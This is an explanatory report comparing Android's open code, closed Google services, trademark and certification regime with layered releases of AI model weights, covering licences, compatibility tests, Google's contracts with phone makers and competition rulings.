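# Android's tiered openness as a precedent for releasing AI model weights in layers

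## What are the layers of Android and of an AI model release?

Android is an operating system for phones, tablets and other devices. It runs the hardware, and apps depend on it. Google leads its development and publishes its source code for anyone to use. Most Android phones sold also contain Google apps and services whose code Google does not publish, and a manufacturer may market a device as "Android" only if it meets Google's compatibility requirements. Of these three layers (the source code, Google's apps and services, and the Android name), only the source code is open to everyone, although many people think of Android as open.

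Some AI developers have begun to do something similar, publishing one model that anyone can download and keeping a stronger one on their own computers, where customers can use it without getting a copy. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes OpenAI and Google as working this way. Commentators have compared open releases to Android since 2023, usually in a sentence or two. Testing the comparison takes more care, because "open" means something different in AI than in software.

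### Code, licences, forks and names

Programmers write software as source code, instructions in a language that people can read. A computer translates the code into a form it can run. Companies that sell closed software usually deliver only the translated form, which customers can use but can hardly change. Anyone who has the source code can see how the program works, change it and build a new version.

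Copyright law forbids copying code without permission, even for someone who already has it. A licence grants that permission, and an open-source licence grants it to everyone. The usual standard for open-source licences is the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. According to Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Open-Access AI* (2024), it requires that people may redistribute and modify the program, that they get the source in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, and that the licence not exclude any group of users or any purpose.

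A fork is a version of a program that someone builds from its published source code and develops independently. Amazon's Fire OS is a fork of Android.

Trademark law lets the owner of a product's name stop others from selling their goods under it. Permission to copy a program need not include permission to use its name, so a company can give its code away and still decide which products carry the name.

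### Android's three layers

Android's published code is called the Android Open Source Project (AOSP). AOSP's *Architecture overview* calls it a complete and fully functional implementation of the platform. Google released most of it under the Apache License, according to *Mobile GIS and Open Source Platform Based on Android* (2014), and device makers may add their own closed extensions to set their products apart. AOSP's developer documentation states that anyone can download the code, modify it and put it on a device without contributing any code.

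Android's code is open, but Google leads the project and decides which outside contributions to accept into the official version. For example, according to the same documentation, Google would decline an alternative set of programming interfaces for apps written in C++. Developers who disagree with a decision are free to fork the code.

Google Mobile Services (GMS) form the closed layer. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) lists what they contain: Google's core apps, such as Chrome, Drive and Maps; the Play Store, through which most users get their other apps; and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call on another. An app written to call Google's services cannot do so on a phone that runs AOSP alone, even though the underlying operating system is the same.

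The remaining layer is the name. Android Developers' *Brand guidelines* allow the "Android" trademark on hardware, packaging and marketing only for Android-compatible devices, and the name "Google Play" only for devices licensed to use the store. A compatible device meets the requirements in Google's Compatibility Definition Document and passes the Compatibility Test Suite, a set of automated tests. Devices must also be compatible to include the closed layer, but the Android Open Source Project offers compatible devices only "potential licensure" of the Play Store and GMS, so a maker whose device passes every test still needs Google's consent.

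### Weights, base models and safety tuning

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with arbitrary values and run the model on many examples, while a training program adjusts the numbers slightly each time. The resulting file can be very large. The weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes.

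The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines pre-training as the initial and most computationally demanding stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller and more selective body of data. When that data teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful uses, the result is a safety-tuned variant. This variant is the same kind of file as the base model, with some of the numbers changed, and has no separate refusal component that a developer could lock.

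Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, partly because of low-rank adaptation. A layer of a model can be pictured as a square table of numbers with *d* rows and *d* columns, so changing the whole table takes *d* × *d* new numbers. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two thin tables, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *d*, and multiplies them to get the changes. This takes only 2*dr* numbers. With *d* at 4,096 and *r* at 8, the count falls from about 16.8 million to 65,536. Outsiders can afford this kind of fine-tuning, and they can use it to remove safety training as well as add it.

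### Using a model and holding a copy

In a hosted service, a company runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests and receive answers through a chatbot or an API. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and replace the model overnight. When a model is released as a download, users run the weights on their own or rented machines, and the download doesn't include whatever filters the developer has built around its service. Many users of downloadable models still never download the weights themselves, because they buy access from an inference provider, a company that runs models for customers, often models that others developed.

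Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access to an AI model, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, they can use it through a particular application, at the third through an API, and at the fourth through an API that also lets customers fine-tune it. At the last three levels, outsiders get a copy of the model. The developer releases the weights alone at the fifth level, the weights, code and data with restrictions on use at the sixth, and all of these without restrictions at the seventh.

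A model at any of the last three levels is open-weight, but only the last clearly deserves to be called open source. Most well-known downloadable models fall short of that level because their developers withhold the training data and training code. Nobel and colleagues compared the licence of Meta's Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Definition. The licence met the requirements on redistribution and derived works. It failed because it excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, forbids certain uses, and has terms that change when someone builds the model into a product. Meta could fix those failures by redrafting the licence. Redrafting would not fix the remaining failure, which is that weights without the training data are not the form in which an engineer would choose to make fundamental changes.

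Nobel and colleagues conclude from this that a fine-tuned model is not a true fork. Someone who forks AOSP starts with the code that Google's own engineers work on, whereas someone who fine-tunes Llama has the finished model but not what was used to make it, and could not have built Llama 3 out of Llama 2. The argument is persuasive about building successors, but it matters less to someone who only wants the present model to behave differently, since fine-tuning is often enough for that. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, which a customer installs and runs without seeing the source. By that comparison, a weights file is more like one of Google's closed apps than like AOSP, although it is much easier to alter than a closed app.

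A download may also come with commercial conditions. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that lets companies use the model internally. However, any firm with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 as a cloud service. The newsletter Interconnected expects almost every such provider to exceed that threshold. The licence therefore creates a class of approved hosts, though they qualify by signing a contract rather than by passing a test, as Android phones do.

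### The layers side by side

Base models and safety-tuned variants share a row below, because once a developer has published either of them the same facts hold for both.

| Layer | Who holds a copy | Who can change it | What the owner can refuse | What the owner can take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android code (AOSP) | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone, in their own copy | Contributions to the official version | No code already published; Google can only stop publishing new versions |
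| Google's apps and services (GMS) | Licensed phone makers and their customers; Google runs the online part | Google | A licence to install them | Licences for future devices, and the online services |
| The name "Android" | Nobody; it is a permission | Google, which sets the conditions | Use on devices that are not compatible | Permission for future products |
| Open weights, base or safety-tuned | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the skill and hardware to fine-tune; full retraining needs the original data | Uses that the licence excludes | No copy already downloaded; only later versions |
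| Hosted service | The company that runs it | That company; customers only as far as it offers fine-tuning | An account, a request or a type of use | Access, at any time |
| Approved hosting of open weights | The inference provider | The provider, within its agreement | The agreement | The agreement, if its terms allow; not the file |

The table shows that the layers of Android and of an AI model release are similar in form. The owner cannot take back AOSP or open weights once they are released, but can still cut off access to GMS or a hosted model. Whether the matching layers have the same effect is an open question. When Google refuses GMS to a phone maker, the phone maker loses the store where its customers expect to find their apps. It is far from obvious that a company running a downloaded model loses anything comparable when the developer denies it access to the hosted one.

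### Where the comparison comes from

Meta's first Llama model prompted the comparison. Meta announced it in February 2023 without publishing the weights openly, but somebody leaked them within about a week, and outside developers quickly began to improve the model. A Google employee wrote an internal memo about it, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. He judged Meta the clear winner because so much free outside work was now built on its design, and Meta could use the results directly in its products. He wrote that Google had profited in the same way from Chrome and Android, by "owning the platform where innovation happens".

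Sernau meant influence. He also told his colleagues that they could not hope to "both drive innovation and control it", but Android, his own example, is evidence against this. Google published the code and kept a good deal of control through the closed apps and the Android name, neither of which the memo discusses.

Later commentary on Llama used the comparison in the same sense. The NZ Herald wrote of a subsequent release that Meta lacks a large cloud business through which to sell AI and hoped instead for the kind of influence over technology that Android gives Google over the mobile industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned against closed models by likening them to the rules and fees that Apple imposes on developers of phone apps. He cited Linux, which no single company owns, as the precedent for Llama. Nolan wrote in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (August 2026)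 that Llama had won Meta influence over the wider field, while rivals with closed models took more of the revenue.

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, adopted the comparison as a slogan. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that its Qwen models aimed to become the "Android" of the AI era. In the full speech, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he described large models as the next operating system, standing between users, software and computing power, and Alibaba's cloud as the computer that would run it. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) interpreted this as a platform strategy and contrasted it with the more closed, iPhone-like path of Alibaba's rival ByteDance. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also cites Android as a case of openness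 coordinating many firms around one platform. It adds that Huawei backed another open system, OpenHarmony, after restrictions cut it off from important layers of Android that Google controlled.

Quality is only a minor part of the comparison. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, who blogs as apenwarr (2026), called for a "balancing Android of AI", made of open parts that users put together themselves. He accepted that the parts might fit together less perfectly than an iPhone's. He treats uneven quality as a tradeoff for openness, whereas Google wrote its compatibility tests to limit one kind of unevenness, phones on which apps fail to run.

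*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) is the nearest thing to an argument for such tests in AI, though it does not mention Android. It discusses a comparison of companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Most hosts reached a median score of 93.3% on a mathematics exam, but Microsoft's Azure service reached 80.0% because it was running older software that ignored a setting for how much the model should reason. Microsoft fixed the fault. Willison wanted a conformance suite that hosts or their customers could run themselves, and then learned that OpenAI had already added a compatibility test to the model's public code repository.

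## How does open Android code become a certified Android phone?

A manufacturer can build phones on Android's published code and sell them without asking Google. It must meet further requirements to advertise them as Android phones or include Google's apps. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* lists three steps: put the AOSP code on the device, comply with the Compatibility Definition Document (CDD), and pass the Compatibility Test Suite (CTS). These steps are free and need no permission. The manufacturer can then approach Google about a Google Mobile Services (GMS) licence and the use of the Android name. Both depend on contracts, some of which have restricted even phones without Google apps.

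### What the open-source licence allows

The Apache License 2.0, which covers most of AOSP, allows commercial use. Its copyright permission is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable, so Google cannot withdraw it from a maker whose product it dislikes. Anyone who passes the code on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed, but they do not have to publish their changes. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a stricter licence that requires a maker that ships a modified kernel to offer the modified source code as well.

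The Apache License also covers patents. Each contributor gives users of the code permission to use any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A company can lose this permission, but not the copyright permission, by suing someone with a claim that the code infringes a patent.

The licence grants no trademark rights beyond the customary use of a name to describe where the code came from. A phone maker can therefore say that its system derives from Android, but the licence gives it no right to sell the product as an Android phone.

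Google's apps fall outside the licence because Google never released them under it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), on Google's contracts with phone makers, describes the published code as covering only the basic features of an operating system. So a maker needs Google's consent only for the Android name, Google's apps and the APIs that come with them.

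### The compatibility rules and tests

Google issues a new edition of the Compatibility Definition Document (CDD) for each version of Android, and the one for Android 12 is 142 pages long, according to Android Authority.

Some of the requirements are basic. A device must have at least one display, a microphone and audio output, a minimum screen size and basic security features, according to examples from Google in *Appendix C*, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published with a decision in October 2025. Other requirements are more specific. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 16 Compatibility Definition* requires 64-bit handheld devices, except low-memory models, to support version 1.1 of Vulkan, a standard interface for drawing graphics.

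The CTS cannot detect every breach of these requirements. For example, the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document* explains that a test can confirm that a graphics interface is present and behaves correctly, but no software can confirm that the picture appears on the screen. A phone could therefore pass every test and still be incompatible. The written rules also have gaps, and the edition for Android 7.1 made the maker responsible for compatibility with existing devices wherever the document and the tests left something out or were unclear.

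Makers run the CTS themselves. It is free to download, and Google designed it for repeated use during development so that no maker would have to send a device to an outside laboratory. The programme overview therefore promises "no required certifications" and no certification fees.

That promise covers only compatibility. A maker that wants GMS also needs Google's approval, and its device must pass further tests. emteria's *GTS Google* describes several of these tests. The GMS Test Suite checks whether the device meets the basic requirements for a GMS licence. The Security Test Suite checks that the maker has installed security patches properly. Vendor tests check that customised Android code works with the device's cameras, Wi-Fi chips and other components.

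Google or an outside laboratory acting for it carries out the certification process, which takes more than 60 hours, according to Bayton's guide *How to check if an Android device is GMS/Play Protect certified?* The hardware maker Penguin Solutions says in *Enabling Google Mobile Services on our Android Devices* that Google had authorised four such companies around 2020. A device that completes the process is called "Play Protect certified", after the anti-malware software that comes with it. So a phone can be compatible based on its maker's own tests without being certified.

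Certification also lets Google push makers towards newer software. Penguin Solutions reported that from February 2020 Google would certify new devices only if they ran Android 10. Makers could still build phones with Android 9, because its open-source licence never expires, but new models running it could not include Google's apps.

Little public information is available about the cost of certification. emteria, which sells Android software to device makers, cites an estimate of about $10,000 per device model and advises makers to get quotes from testing companies. That works out to one cent per device for a million phones and $2 per device for 5,000 industrial handhelds, not including what the maker pays its own engineers to fix problems found in testing. Bayton lists cost as one reason some makers leave out GMS, particularly on cheap devices. The licence may carry a separate fee, which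 one report mentioned by emteria put at $40 per device. In Britain the fee varies with the type of device, its characteristics and where the customer activates it, but the regulator has kept the rates confidential.

### The contracts behind Google's apps

Before Google licenses GMS to a maker, the maker must promise to keep its Android devices compatible. Makers originally did this by signing an anti-fragmentation agreement (AFA). In 2016 Google replaced the AFA with the Android Compatibility Commitment (ACC), in which makers agree to follow a baseline version of Android defined in the CDD. According to the UK government, Google also requires the ACC from any maker that wants to market a device under the Android name, so passing the tests is not enough to use the name.

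The Anti-Fragmentation Agreement (AFA) required all of a maker's phones that ran Android or a fork of it to comply with the Compatibility Definition Document (CDD), even those without Google apps. A maker could not sell compatible phones with the Play Store alongside incompatible Android phones without it.

Google's stated reason was fragmentation, the spread of versions so different that an app written for one fails on another. Developers then have to write several versions of each app, and apps that customers relied on stop working. In the UK government's *Appendix E*, a 2022 account of these contracts, Google pointed to Symbian, an earlier phone operating system. By Google's estimate, Symbian had 73% of the market in 2007 and had almost disappeared by 2013, because its owners never set a single standard for apps. On its own, this is weak evidence about the effects of fragmentation, because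 Symbian was also competing with the iPhone and Android in those years. Google also compared itself with Apple, which makes every iPhone and can keep them compatible by its own decision, whereas Google needs many separate companies to agree.

Makers licensed Google's apps through the Mobile Application Distribution Agreement (MADA), which they could sign only after signing an AFA. From at least January 2011, a maker that wanted the Play Store also had to pre-install Google Search, and from August 2012 it had to pre-install the Chrome browser. The MADA did not forbid rival search apps or browsers alongside Google's. A maker could also decide device by device which of its phones would carry GMS, so it could sell phones without Google's apps, but the AFA still required those phones to be compatible.

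These terms now depend on where the maker sells the phone. After the European Commission ruled against Google in 2018, Google introduced a separate version of the MADA for the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the UK. Under it, a maker pays a fee for each device with GMS and places the Play Store and a folder of Google apps on the home screen. Google licenses Search and Chrome separately, for free. In the United States, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) barred Google from requiring makers to take Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or its generative AI products in order to get the Play Store.

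Google also pays makers part of what it earns from advertising on searches made on their phones, through revenue-sharing agreements. Under the early agreements, a maker qualified only if no device across an entire range came with a rival search service. The last of these ended in March 2014. Google gradually replaced them with agreements that applied the same condition to each device separately, so a maker could give up the payment on one model and keep it on another. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the two kinds together covered more than half of the phones and tablets with Google's version of Android sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016. The MADA allowed makers to add a rival search app, but the revenue-sharing agreements ruled this out on the devices they covered.

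More recent agreements in Britain have tiers, and Google pays more to makers that do more to promote its apps. A maker might earn a higher rate by setting Chrome as the default browser or putting it in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen. Google separately pays makers, under placement agreements, for each device that displays Google Search, and pays more if the device also displays Chrome.

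A maker must sign the ACC first, then the European distribution agreement, then the licences for Search and Chrome, and then a placement agreement. Revenue sharing also requires the distribution agreement. The UK government compared fees and payments for five makers that together accounted for around 75% of Android smartphones in Britain in 2024. Each received placement payments that at least covered its GMS fee, plus revenue-sharing payments. The fee is therefore a net cost mainly for a maker that wants the Play Store but declines to promote Search and Chrome.

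### How apps check for certification

Certification still matters once a customer owns the phone, because apps can check for it. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes the tool they use. When a user does something the app's developer wants to protect, such as logging in or making a payment, the app requests a verdict from Google. The verdict indicates whether the app is unmodified, whether the user got it through Google Play, and whether the device is genuine and certified. Based on the verdict, the developer's server can allow the action, allow it with limits, require further proof of identity, or refuse.

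On phones with Android 13 or later, the evidence about the device comes from its hardware. The phone keeps a cryptographic key from Google in protected storage and can use it to attest to the state in which it started up, including whether its bootloader is locked. The bootloader is the program that loads the operating system, and locking it stops an owner from simply substituting another system.

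Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* lists three grades of verdict, as they have stood since May 2025:

- **Basic integrity** means that the request came from a physical Android-powered device. The bootloader may be unlocked and the operating system may be uncertified.
- **Device integrity** means that the bootloader is locked and the phone is running its manufacturer's certified software.
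- **Strong integrity** also requires a security update within the past year.

The middle grade depends on both the phone model and the software running on it, so a certified phone loses that grade if its owner installs a fork. A phone can lose the top grade if its manufacturer stops sending updates. Google estimated that its 2025 changes would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%.

A phone can obtain any of these verdicts only if it has the Play Store and Google Play services, the background software that contains most of Google's APIs. A compatible phone without GMS therefore cannot get a verdict, even if it passed every test in the CTS. Google also permits developers to examine the phone's hardware evidence directly and set their own rules about which operating systems to accept, but this takes more work than relying on Google's verdict.

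Google stresses that the API does not block anyone and that developers decide how to use its results. Some refuse uncertified phones. Signaturgruppen's *Device requirements*, which sets conditions for a login app, requires Play Protect certification and lists phones without Google Play services as unsupported. Uber, TikTok, Stripe and Paytm also use the API, according to Elliott and Lynch (2025), two Google product managers, though this does not show that those companies reject uncertified phones. Elliott and Lynch add that apps using Google's integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Developers who adopt the API may well take other precautions too, so the API may account for only part of the difference.

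An attacker can also fool the check by collecting valid verdicts on a genuine phone and passing them to automated programs running elsewhere. Google advises developers to request a fresh verdict for each sensitive action and to watch for devices that generate suspiciously many.

### Three phones from one maker

Suppose a manufacturer planned to sell three phones in Germany in 2015. The first would have Google's apps. The second would run compatible Android with the manufacturer's own app store. The third would run a fork that the manufacturer had altered so heavily that it no longer met the Compatibility Definition Document (CDD).

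For the first phone, the maker would have taken AOSP, complied with the CDD, passed the CTS and Google's further tests, and signed an AFA and a MADA. It would have pre-installed Google Search and Chrome along with the Play Store. It could also have signed a revenue-sharing agreement, but did not need one to sell the phone.

The second phone needed the same code and had to meet the same compatibility rules, but it required no GMS licence and did not have to include Google Search or Chrome. The maker could still call it an Android phone, but some apps written for Google's APIs would not have worked properly on it. Such apps have since become common. According to UK government figures from Google, between 70% and 80% of the apps in the Play Store used at least one API from Google Play services in April 2022. Huawei was selling phones of this type at the time, with a version of Android that met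 Google's compatibility requirements and Huawei's own services in place of GMS.

The third phone needed only the code. The Apache License allowed the maker to alter AOSP as much as it wished and sell the result, provided that it did not use the Android name. But the maker had signed an AFA to sell the first phone, and the AFA prohibited the third, even though that phone contained none of Google's apps. Selling it would not have infringed copyright, but it would have breached the contract on which the first phone's Google licence depended.

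| | With Google's apps | Compatible, without Google's apps | Incompatible fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use AOSP | From the open-source licence | From the open-source licence | From the open-source licence |
| CDD and CTS | Required | Required | Not met |
| "Android" name | Available | Available | Not available |
| GMS licence | Required | Not needed | Not available |
| Play Integrity verdict today | Yes; the grade depends on its software | None | None |
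| Sale by a maker bound by an AFA in 2015 | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Sale by a maker bound by the ACC in the European Economic Area or UK today | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The maker could have changed the fork until it met the CDD, which would have made the third phone another version of the second. It could have abandoned the fork. Or it could have given up Google's apps on all its phones and sold the fork, as companies that had never signed an AFA were free to do.

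Amazon had not agreed to any restriction on selling Fire OS, its own Android fork, but other companies' AFAs hindered its search for manufacturers to build Fire OS devices. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon they were concerned that such a deal would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google attributed the failure of Fire OS to several other causes, including the lack of the Play Store. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's General Court accepted that other causes might have contributed but found that the AFAs had still closed off the business those manufacturers could have provided.

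A maker in the same position today could sell all three phones in Germany. To comply with the Commission's 2018 decision, Google removed the compatibility promise for phones and tablets supplied to the European Economic Area and the UK. But the third phone still could not carry the Android name, and Google would refuse to license its apps for it.

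## Why do most phone makers accept Google's conditions?

Few phone makers in Britain or the EU use their freedom to sell Android forks or phones without Google's apps. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Google's contracts with the five largest makers of Android phones in the country. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* of July 2025, each had signed every agreement Google offered.

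Most phone makers accept Google's conditions mainly because a phone without the Play Store and Google's programming interfaces cannot run many of the apps customers expect. Google also pays makers, and no other company offers them an established operating system to license.

### The Play Store and the closed interfaces

The Play Store accounted for more than 90% of first-time app downloads on British phones and tablets with Google's version of Android in 2024, and it listed between two and three million apps. A phone maker that goes without it has to open its own store and persuade developers to fill it. Developers want to reach many users, and users want many apps, so a new store struggles to attract either group without the other.

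The CMA gathered evidence from 55 app developers. All but one distributed their apps through both the Play Store and Apple's App Store. Seven also used Amazon's store and two used Huawei's, mostly as an addition to the Play Store. Twenty-four complained about how Google ran the Play Store, for example about how hard it was for users to discover apps, but none of the 55 planned to leave. One large developer said that without the Play Store it would lose roughly half the British market.

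Even a developer who is willing to use another store may have to rewrite the app first. For example, push notifications, the messages that appear when an app is closed, usually go from the developer's server to Google's servers and then to Google Play services on the phone, which keeps one connection open for all the apps. On a phone without Play services, the messages never arrive unless the developer has built in another route. Apps depend on Google in similar ways for maps, sign-in, payments and location.

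This dependence grew over time. The EU's General Court found that the technological gap between Google's closed interfaces and the published code widened throughout Google's infringement of competition law, from January 2011 to July 2018. Google did not dispute this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court added that apps would malfunction without the interfaces and that fixing them would be expensive. It concluded that Google gave makers a reason to sign the anti-fragmentation agreement (AFA) by requiring them to sign it before they could get the interfaces.

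The gap can widen without Google removing anything from the open code. Google can add a new function only to the closed layer, or it can stop improving an open component and develop a closed successor. Early versions of Android came with open apps for search, music and the calendar, but Google later developed closed versions and neglected the open ones. The open code still includes an interface that gives apps the phone's location, but Google recommends the one in Play services, which combines satellite, Wi-Fi and mobile signals more efficiently. Once most developers follow that advice, their apps rely on an interface that a phone without Play services lacks, even though the phone's open interface still works.

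Google also had an engineering reason for this. Makers are often slow to send out new versions of Android, and some cheap phones never get one. Google can update Play services itself within days on phones from every maker. Developers get new functions on old phones, and users get some security fixes they would otherwise miss.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Google can inspect or repair the closed part. *A New Direction for the Mobile Industry* (Graham, 2023) describes a failure in late 2018, when every app that used Google Maps crashed for several hours. Uber's app failed intermittently for three more days. Ty Smith, an engineer at Uber, said the company normally reviews the outside code it relies on but could not do this for Play services, which is closed and updates itself. Uber has asked Google to publish key parts of Play services.

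A maker that refuses Google's licence has to replace this whole layer, which provides hundreds of services. Graham concludes that this is too much work for most makers outside China. His paper, for the Linux Foundation, is not neutral: it argues for open alternatives to Google's services and has a foreword from Futurewei, Huawei's research company in the United States. It also quotes Esper, a company that manages fleets of devices for businesses, which is more optimistic and says that a maker can often get equivalent functions from the open code with careful design. That is more realistic for a payment terminal with three apps than for a phone whose owner may want any of two million.

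### Google's payments and its bargaining position

Google's payments to phone makers make refusal even more expensive. For the five largest makers in Britain, these payments exceed the licence fees. The CMA estimated the net payments for 2024 at less than £50 million for the lowest-paid of the five and between £100 million and £200 million for the highest-paid.

Phone makers need the licence to qualify for revenue sharing, so the CMA's *Overview of Google’s agreements with OEMs and MNOs* treats the payments as a reason to stay with Android as well as to promote Google Search and Chrome. A company with a rival operating system would have to make up for both the lost payments and the lost apps.

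Phone makers told the Competition and Markets Authority that Android was the only established mobile operating system they could license, and that they expected no other in Britain in the next five years. Apple doesn't license its system to other makers. Google, by contrast, can choose among many makers and has made its own Pixel phones since 2016. Pixels were at most 5% of active Android devices in Britain in 2024, so Google still needs other makers as a group, but it could probably manage without most of them individually.

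Events in Europe since 2018 help to separate the effect of these incentives from the effect of the contracts. Google stopped requiring makers there to keep every Android phone compatible, and forks did not spread. The CMA found that mobile systems other than those of Google, Apple and Amazon had negligible shares in Britain. This suggests that the apps and the payments are enough to keep most makers from using forks, even without a ban. The evidence is not conclusive, because makers prefer to design a phone once and sell it in many countries, and because the contracts had already barred the largest makers from using forks for years before 2018.

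### Amazon's Fire OS

Amazon had money, a well-known brand and its own app store, yet Fire OS failed commercially. One explanation is that Amazon had trouble finding manufacturers, six of which cited their agreements with Google. Another, which Google gave in reply, is that Fire OS lacked the Play Store. If the agreements caused the failure, removing them should give forks a chance, but if the missing store did, removing them would change little. The General Court did not have to choose between these explanations, but it observed that any other causes were "not independent of Google's commercial policy", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Google itself had decided to reserve the Play Store, which the General Court called a "must have", for makers that accepted its terms.

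Fire OS did survive on tablets. Amazon's devices made up 5% to 10% of all active phones and tablets in Britain in every year from 2017 to 2024. Amazon sells no phones there, and tablets were only 21% of active devices in 2024, so about a quarter of British tablets, or somewhat more, ran Fire OS. This was despite Amazon's store having only around a third as many apps as the Play Store. People can probably tolerate a smaller choice of apps on a cheap tablet for films, books and games than on the phone they use for banking and travel. Amazon also sells the films and books, so it has less need than other makers to profit from the device.

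The CMA still considered Fire OS a weak competitor. Among the Google documents it reviewed, only three mentioned the system.

### Huawei, and phones in China

Huawei is a better test than Amazon of what Google's services are worth, because it was already a leading phone maker when US restrictions cut it off from them in May 2019. It did not need to find a manufacturer willing to defy Google, and it had the engineers to write replacements. It put its own services and app store, AppGallery, on compatible Android.

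Devices with Huawei's own services never exceeded 5% of active phones and tablets in Britain from 2020 onwards. Huawei told the CMA that it sold its last phone model there in early 2023 and has introduced none since.

From 2020 the United States also restricted Huawei's supply of advanced chips, which would have hurt its sales whatever software it used. But the chip restrictions affected its phones everywhere, whereas losing Google's services made little difference in China, where phones did not have them to begin with. Huawei has kept a substantial business there. According to the CMA, Huawei (in China) and Amazon are the only companies besides Apple and Google whose mobile systems have gained a significant number of users. Huawei's own operating system, HarmonyOS, has also made some progress in China. The contrast between China and other markets suggests that Google's services mattered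 a great deal abroad, though it cannot show exactly how much, because Chinese buyers may have favoured a domestic company under foreign pressure.

China also shows that Android phones can sell in very large numbers without Google. Graham notes that Google Mobile Services are not available there. Phone makers and Chinese internet companies run the app stores instead, and developers write for those. The European Commission found that Google dominated the worldwide market for Android app stores, but it excluded China from that market.

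Xiaomi and Oppo sell phones with Google's services in Britain and without them in China, though they have the same engineers and the same open code in both places. In China, no competitor has the Play Store either, so a maker loses no customers by lacking it, and developers who want to reach users there cannot rely on Google's interfaces. In Britain, a customer who finds an app missing can buy a different Android phone that has it. A maker's need for Google's licence therefore depends as much on what its competitors offer as on what the open code lacks.

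A Chinese company that had signed the AFA to sell phones abroad could not put an incompatible fork on the phones it sold in China, even though those phones came without Google's services.

### GrapheneOS

GrapheneOS is a version of Android for people who want stronger security and privacy than their phone came with. A small non-profit builds it from AOSP, mainly for Google's Pixel phones, and users install it themselves. It comes without Google's apps, but users can install the Play Store and Play services as ordinary apps, without the special access to the phone that these apps have on a certified device.

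This avoids much of the problem with closed interfaces, since most apps that call Play services work. But the phone is still uncertified, so GrapheneOS fails the middle grade of Google's Play Integrity check, and a bank that requires that grade will reject GrapheneOS users. The phone may be more secure than many certified models that stopped getting updates years ago, but the middle grade does not measure that. Developers can accept GrapheneOS by checking the phone's hardware evidence directly, as the project asks them to do.

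GrapheneOS can operate this way because it doesn't sell its own phones in shops and has no payments from Google to lose. Its users are few and unusually willing to put up with inconvenience. The CMA similarly described CalyxOS, another privacy-focused version of Android, as a niche product and a poor alternative for most users.

### Skyhook and Google's discretion

Makers that depend on certification also depend on how Google interprets its own rules. The best-known dispute involved Skyhook Wireless, whose software worked out a phone's position from nearby Wi-Fi networks and competed with a Google service. In 2010 Motorola agreed to put Skyhook's software on its Android phones, then backed out after Google told it that the phones would not be compatible.

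Skyhook sued Google in a Massachusetts state court, claiming that Google had used compatibility as a pretext to interfere with Skyhook's contracts with Motorola and Samsung. Google replied that Skyhook's software reported positions calculated from Wi-Fi as if they came from satellites, which broke the compatibility rules and would corrupt the location data that Google collected from phones.

The case made internal Google emails public. In one from August 2010, a manager on the Android team wrote that phone makers could see Google was "using compatibility as a club" to get what it wanted. Even so, the judge ruled against Skyhook without a trial, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the ruling in 2014.

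So the litigation does not establish that Google acted unlawfully or that its technical objection was false, but it does show how much power a certifier can have over a phone maker. Motorola could have contested Google's reading of the rules, but it had less to lose by dropping Skyhook. A dispute would have made its phone miss the launch date, and every other Motorola phone with Google's apps depended on the same relationship with Google.

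The same pressure applies to hardware. According to Graham, a maker that wants to use a new type of sensor has to clear it with Google or risk failing certification, which already takes months. Google has a legitimate interest in this, since an app cannot use a sensor that behaves differently on every phone. But a maker has to plan for a possible refusal even when it believes its design follows the rules.

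### Changes to how Google publishes the code

Google has recently made the open layer less useful to people outside its programme without changing the open-source licence. The first change came at the end of March 2025. Until then, Google wrote some parts of Android, such as the Bluetooth software, in a public branch, a working copy of the code where outsiders could see each change as it happened. It then moved all of this work to an internal branch open only to companies with a GMS licence, so outsiders now see the code only when Google publishes a finished version.

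Google stopped developing Android in public because the public and internal branches kept drifting apart, and its engineers spent time reconciling them. Most phone makers noticed no difference because they had a licence and already worked from the internal branch. Independent developers could no longer see upcoming changes early, and they found it harder to contribute fixes because the code might already have changed inside Google.

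When Google released Android 16 in June 2025, it also stopped publishing files that adapt the code to its Pixel phones. Projects such as GrapheneOS had relied on those files and had to reconstruct them. Some developers feared that Google meant to abandon AOSP, but Seang Chau, the Google vice-president in charge of Android, publicly denied it.

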